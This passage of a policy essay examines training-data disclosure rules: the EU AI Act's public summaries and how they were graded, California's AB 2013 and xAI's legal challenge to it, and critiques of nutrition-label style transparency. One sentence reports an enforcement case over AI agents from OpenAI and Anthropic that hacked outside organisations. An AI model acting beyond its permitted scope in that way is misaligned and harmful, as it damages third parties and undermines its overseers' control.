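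This account of their case comes from two opponents, Zuzanna Warso of the advocacy group Open Future and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, in Open Future's *Gutting AI transparency in the name of deregulation will not help Europe* (2025). They reply that developers had not specified which information was a trade secret under EU law, or which disclosure would create which vulnerability. On cost, they say that developers with normal internal records already have almost everything the summary needs. They suspect that developers really want to avoid lawsuits over copyright and personal data and to keep competitors out.

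The trade-secret objection is the hardest to dismiss. Rivals can learn from a list of sources which data was worth collecting, and Chmielinski and their co-authors accept that owners may redact information essential to their competitiveness. Companies that fear lawsuits also act rationally in staying vague, but lawmakers have little reason to allow this, since the summary is partly meant to help people find out whether a company has used their work or personal data.

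The final template satisfied neither side. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Open Future doubted that it would deliver the promised accountability. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the group complained that the template accepts broad ranges where its own draft had asked for precise figures on size, composition and origin. It added that major providers were releasing models without meeting even this lower standard. The model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, referred broadly to data that the company "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations".

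### What providers have published

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has made the most thorough check of the summaries. Its method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a paper for the academic fairness and accountability conference FAccT. The lab grades each summary for transparency (how clear, complete and detailed it is) and usefulness (how well people can use it to exercise their rights). The researchers searched exhaustively and found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began.

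That month, the Commission was questioning whether leading companies complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In March there was still nothing to assess from OpenAI, Google or xAI, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*.

By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries and judged that another 20 were missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives average grades of mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. By early December the Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, and its list of missing ones had grown to 46.

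OpenAI, Google and xAI all published summaries between March and August, as enforcement approached. The timing suggests that the threat of fines influenced them more than the duty to publish, which had already applied for months. The rise from 39 to 80 summaries is a weaker sign of progress, because companies kept releasing models. Some of the newly found summaries also cover older models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1 from 2023, which do not need one until August 2027.

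The December grades, from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, show a wide gap between developers who build openly and the largest companies.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
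| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

Across all developers, only 11 of the 64 graded summaries earned a B or better for usefulness, and 27 got D+ or lower. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, which are near the top of Mamirov and colleagues' general scorecard, did no better than C+ for transparency in this grading. They document their models' behaviour much more fully than their data.

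Pleias, a French company, and the Swiss AI Initiative have far smaller budgets than OpenAI or Google, so their grades undermine the argument that a good summary costs too much. The grades are weaker evidence against the argument that a summary would reveal trade secrets, because a developer that already builds from open data gives away little by listing it and may have less reason to fear lawsuits.

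The grades also depend on the Lab's reading of the law. The Mozilla Foundation funded the study, and Gahntz had campaigned for a more demanding template before he helped to grade the results. The Lab publishes its notes on each summary, so a provider can dispute them point by point. The Lab's lack of access to the data is a larger limitation. It can only compare each summary with the template and the Act, so a detailed but false summary could get a good grade.

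### What the summaries leave out

The August assessment identified omissions that anyone can check. The Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Anthropic's summary contained no information on scraped domains, even though Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Some companies, including Mistral, also did not name their crawlers, which website owners need to know to block them.

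Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows through dated releases, but did not say which release they used. Someone who knew the release could search it for their own pages. Without that information, they know only that their work might be in the training data.

Other statements were too vague to rely on. Anthropic wrote that "some data" came from before a given date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it filtered anything. In the section on illegal content in its summary for Grok, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

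The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation. Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important differences.

This practice makes it hard to count missing summaries. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lab acknowledges that one document might legally cover both if Sol is built on Luna without major changes. The Lab's list of missing summaries, which it calls preliminary, includes 46 models, of which 14 are from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary that the Lab could find. The Lab has since found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance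 and DeepSeek, which received grades between D and C+.

### The AI Office's response

Euractiv reported in August that AI companies and the EU disagreed over the disclosures. Citing Euractiv, the Lab says the AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply. The Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If talks fail, it can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also fine a provider for giving inaccurate answers to its requests.

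According to WilmerHale, the AI Office does not plan to audit the content of training data. It can still act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts. Since August, it has also run a confidential reporting channel for people who work with providers. An engineer who knows a summary is false may be the only person outside management able to report it.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes this as the end of a very cooperative period. Some rules for imposing fines were still in draft in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would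 each restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

By early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced a fine or any other formal decision over a public summary. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first test of the rules as a case about AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations.

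## Does required disclosure lead to accountability?

Governments have begun to require disclosure of training data partly because of work by Chmielinski and others. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits academic advocates of "nutrition facts" for AI with helping to bring about the EU AI Act's data summaries and a similar California law, AB 2013. It cites two papers that Chmielinski co-wrote, the 2018 proposal for the Dataset Nutrition Label and the CLeAR framework.

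Shen and colleagues at Stanford University support data transparency but argue that the laws fall short of their aims. They describe three gaps. The specification gap is between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. The enforcement gap is between the legal duty to disclose and any check that companies fulfil it truthfully. The impact gap is between disclosure and a change in what developers do.

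### Levels of data transparency

Shen and colleagues sort data transparency into levels because people use the term to mean very different things. The examples in the table apply these levels to Chmielinski's imagined diabetes model.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data's content, size, sources and processing | "10,000 adult records, duplicates removed" |
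| 1b. Supply chain information | How, when and from whom the developer got the data, with consent, licences and labour | "Licensed from clinics in one region" |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no answer about whether a given item is in the data | A patient asks whether the company used her record |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or samples from it | An auditor reads 500 records chosen at random |
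| 2c. Full access | All the data | An auditor counts the children |

Dataset Nutrition Labels and the public summaries under AB 2013 and the EU AI Act are level 1 documents. Level 1 statements are hard to check from outside the company. Nobody can find out by questioning a model whether patients consented, or what a company paid the people who labelled their records. Level 2 gives an auditor more to check, but it costs more and can expose trade secrets. Even then, an auditor can test whether a model learned from the records a company hands over, but can hardly show that the company held nothing back.

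### How AB 2013 lost its detail

AB 2013 began in January 2024 as a consumer protection bill. A California Assembly committee argued that people could not make informed purchases without knowing what data went into AI products. According to Shen and colleagues, the judiciary committee drew on the CLeAR paper when it presented data transparency as a way to reduce bias, false answers, and privacy and copyright problems.

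Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", let developers give the size of a dataset as a range, and limited the law to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The law therefore doesn't cover Chmielinski's main examples, such as a diabetes score or a credit model. The California Labor Federation had backed the bill because it was concerned about AI used in hiring and evaluating staff, but many of those systems probably fall outside the law too.

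California's disclosure requirement took effect on 1 January 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that developers must post a summary of their training data on their website before they offer Californians a generative system or a substantial update. The law also covers releases since January 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, any copyrighted or personal content, how the developer cleaned them, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but not small companies. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that companies that materially modify someone else's model may also have to comply.

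### What a summary cannot reveal

An illustrator who wants to know whether a model learned from her drawings may find a source and a range of dates in an AB 2013 summary, but not whether her drawings were included. She would need membership access to check, which Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires.

She cannot reliably get the answer from the model either. A model can retain a work without reproducing it on request, so failing to extract it proves little. A model can also join fragments from elsewhere to produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. Even an inspector who searched the full dataset for the exact words could miss a paraphrase or a translation.

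In *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026), law professor Matulionyte counts more than 40 pending lawsuits against AI producers and points out that copyright holders must first prove that a company used their work. Matulionyte finds that publishing datasets, summarising them and having them certified may each suit some datasets but not others.

Auditors have a similar difficulty checking whether data is representative. A label can disclose a gap, such as that the data covers only adults. But to confirm that the data is representative, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

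Representative data is also neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 patient records (5 per cent) are children's, but children will make up 30 per cent of the patients it serves. During training, engineers can weight each child's record by 6 (30 ÷ 5) and each adult's by about 0.74 (70 ÷ 95), so that children's records carry 30 per cent of the total weight. The model may then work well for children, although it was trained on only 500 of their records. Conversely, if doctors tend to diagnose one ethnic group late, even a perfectly representative dataset will record many sick people in that group as healthy, and a model trained on it will learn the error.

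Chmielinski has a good reply to the point about representative data. The CLeAR framework, which calls documentation "necessary but not sufficient", covers models and systems as well as datasets, so a company that followed it could record the weights alongside the ages. Chmielinski has less to offer the illustrator, because although a label can show that a dataset contains copyrighted material, neither the TED talk nor the CLeAR framework gives individuals a way to check whether their own work is in it.

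### The record of food labels

The United States has a weak record of enforcing the rules on food labels, the model for Chmielinski's project. Shen and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later abandoned random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

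Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over false labels. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola under that law over the label of a pomegranate drink, while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims. Consumer groups can sue under state law, but such cases are expensive and have done little to make labels more reliable overall.

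These figures show that a familiar, standardised label can go largely unchecked even when a laboratory can test the product. Training data is harder to check, because no laboratory can recover a list of sources from a finished model. The food label figures are old, and they don't show that labels are generally false, since vitamin content varies between batches and falls in storage. Injunctions are also only one of the FDA's tools.

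Chmielinski and their co-authors want systems with misleading documentation to be restricted or suspended, a stronger penalty than a fine. But someone must first find the misleading documentation, and Chmielinski has not said who should check for it.

Shen and colleagues want each law to name one main enforcement agency, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They also suggest research on technical checks. A dataset's owner could plant a "canary", a unique invented sentence, and later test whether a model was trained on it. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its data before training and then prove that every training step used only that data. But a canary has to survive a developer's attempts to remove it, and even a trivial change to a text changes its fingerprint.

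### Who can enforce AB 2013?

AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty of its own. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that a legislative committee expected enforcement under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state attorney general sue. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, as Shen and colleagues point out, whereas the EU can fine a provider €15 million or more. California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement.

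Private claimants must show that they lost money because a developer failed to disclose, not because it used their work, and they can obtain only a court order or restitution. A copyright holder would do better to sue for infringement. A developer may prefer to risk a small fine for vague disclosure, because full disclosure could help the other side in a copyright case worth millions. The fine would stay small unless a court counted many separate violations.

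OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all published summaries. OpenAI's short summary groups the data for its systems into broad sources, such as public data, data from partners and information from users. Google wrote one brief statement for generative services from Search to YouTube, and says its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues find Anthropic's the most detailed of the first three, but conclude that none is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train models.

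Unlike the EU, California has no template for the summaries it requires, although the EU's summaries have mostly received poor grades for usefulness even with one. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, California's statute also does not define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be or explain how to disclose enough without exposing trade secrets.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and is too vague.

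On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him saying xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". But xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and he criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

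Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) defends AB 2013 in this court with a comparison to food like Chmielinski's, calling the law "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". Twenty-eight other groups and scholars joined the brief, but Chmielinski did not. The brief stresses how little the law requires, since developers need not hand over datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. California likewise says it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

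This defence may well succeed, but it fits poorly with the purpose of the law. A summary that reveals less is easier to defend in court but less useful to an auditor or an illustrator. xAI has exploited this weakness by arguing that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers, so its competitors would be the ones to benefit. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A legislature that wanted summaries as detailed as Chmielinski's labels would need a convincing answer. The ruling could also affect far more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for similar laws across the United States.

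### Too much to read and little to choose from

Even truthful disclosure may change nothing if its readers cannot understand or act on it. Shen and colleagues cite US home loans, where 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. They recommend writing AI disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else.

Chmielinski can largely accept this criticism, because the CLeAR framework already proposes separate versions of documentation for different audiences. A hospital's purchasing team is more likely to read the documentation than a patient is.

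The shortage of alternatives is a harder problem. Developers train large models on as much of the internet as possible, so someone who objects to the use of copyrighted books may find that every good chatbot was trained on them. Chmielinski's advice to question vendors helps a hospital choosing between several diagnostic tools, but it does little for a person using one of a few similar chatbots. Chmielinski has not explained how disclosure would help that person.

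### Gluten and sesame

Chmielinski argues that a gluten-free claim makes the cook think about ingredients before preparing the food, and expects dataset labels to have the same effect on engineers. But when a US law required food makers to declare sesame, which can cause severe allergic reactions, some declared it on more products or added it to them. Shen and colleagues cite a 2022 Associated Press report headlined "New label law has unintended effect: Sesame in more foods". A bakery that makes sesame buns can leave sesame off the labels of its other bread only by keeping out every trace. Adding a little sesame and declaring it is cheaper and carries little risk of a penalty. People with the allergy then have fewer foods to choose from.

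The incentives differ in the two cases. A restaurant chooses to offer gluten-free food because it attracts customers, and a false claim can make those customers ill and ruin the restaurant's reputation. Under the sesame rule, a food maker takes a risk by leaving sesame off the label but not by listing it unnecessarily.

A company's response to a disclosure rule depends on what each option would cost it. Suppose removing an unwanted ingredient would cost $1 million a year, while declaring it would lose $200,000 in sales. If hiding it carries a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty, the expected cost is $100,000, so hiding is cheapest. If better enforcement raises that chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost of hiding rises to $2 million and the company declares the ingredient instead. It removes the ingredient only if declaring it would lose more than $1 million in sales. Enforcement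 can therefore make labels accurate, but the product improves only if customers can leave or the law also sets a standard for the ingredients.

Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material resembles the sesame response. It could describe almost any dataset, and it probably loses Google few customers because they would find much the same at its competitors. A company selling a diabetes model to hospitals is more like the restaurant, because a hospital that treats children can reject a model trained only on adults. When Article 10 of the EU AI Act starts to apply, it will add the other incentive, a quality standard for the data.

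Chmielinski could reply that "may include" is not actionable under the CLeAR framework, because nobody can base a decision on it. They could also point to the doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering, but she did not fill in her label to satisfy a law. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Model Republic calls Anthropic's AB 2013 summary "maximally vague" and doubts that writing it gave the company a better sense of its data, a doubt that is one critic's guess about what happened inside Anthropic. In the TED talk and the CLeAR framework, Chmielinski does not discuss companies that declare everything safe.

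### Regulating outputs instead

Some critics would rather regulate what AI systems do than the data used to train them. In *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, Castro (2026), who directs the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that governments should act against harmful outputs, such as the release of private information, and leave developers free to train on public web data. Models spread what they learn across billions of internal values, so removing one document's influence after training is extremely difficult. Castro concludes that rules on training data are hard to enforce and warns that they could drive developers to more permissive countries.

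Castro mainly opposes restrictions on using data, which are different from a duty to describe it. Castro also proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect developers who respect websites' opt-out signals, filter out sensitive personal information and provide "high-level transparency about the types of data" they used. AB 2013 requires similar transparency, but as a general duty instead of a condition of legal protection.

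Chmielinski also recommends testing outputs. But tests such as those in *Gender Shades* could not show what caused the harm they revealed, and no test of the diabetes model can show whether patients consented to the use of their records. Castro's point about removing data also supports Chmielinski's case for examining datasets before training, because engineers have good reason to check a dataset early if they cannot easily remove it from a finished model.

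Regulators' limited staff is a stronger argument for putting outputs first. Shen and colleagues warn that policing disclosures can divert enforcement from worse practices. An agency with enough staff either to check 50 summaries or to test five hiring systems might prevent more discrimination by running the tests. Chmielinski has called for both documentation and evaluation, but has not said which an agency should give up when it cannot do both.

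### Shared records of provenance

Other researchers think documentation needs common infrastructure. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) focus on provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it. They found that developers often bundle hundreds of datasets into one collection and lose the original records. A well-written label on each dataset does not help if nobody carries it over to the collection.

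Longpre and colleagues describe four partial solutions. Companies such as Adobe and Microsoft are developing ways to embed a file's history in the file, so that people can detect tampering. Opt-out tools let website owners and artists state how others may use their work. Documentation standards help people describe datasets, and libraries gather those descriptions. These tools often do not work together, and none covers everything, so Longpre and colleagues call for a universal standard. Under their proposal, creators would tag and license their work, developers would document what they used, and regulators would set a minimum standard for major developers and help pay for the libraries.

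They also suggest a safe harbour for organisations that disclose the necessary information about their datasets, because disclosure currently exposes them to lawsuits. This would address the strongest reason companies have to be vague under AB 2013. But if the protection covered copyright claims, the illustrator could learn that a company had used her drawings and be unable to sue.

Chmielinski holds a similar position, and Longpre and colleagues list the Data Nutrition Project's team among those who have called for a standardised database. Embedded records could also keep a label attached to its data, which the Dataset Nutrition Label does not do. Chmielinski has taken no clear position on the safe harbour.

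A shared standard would still depend on the honesty of whoever first fills in the record. Tamper-evident files can show that someone altered an entry later, but a clinic that wrongly recorded its patients' consent would pass the error on to every collection that included its data.
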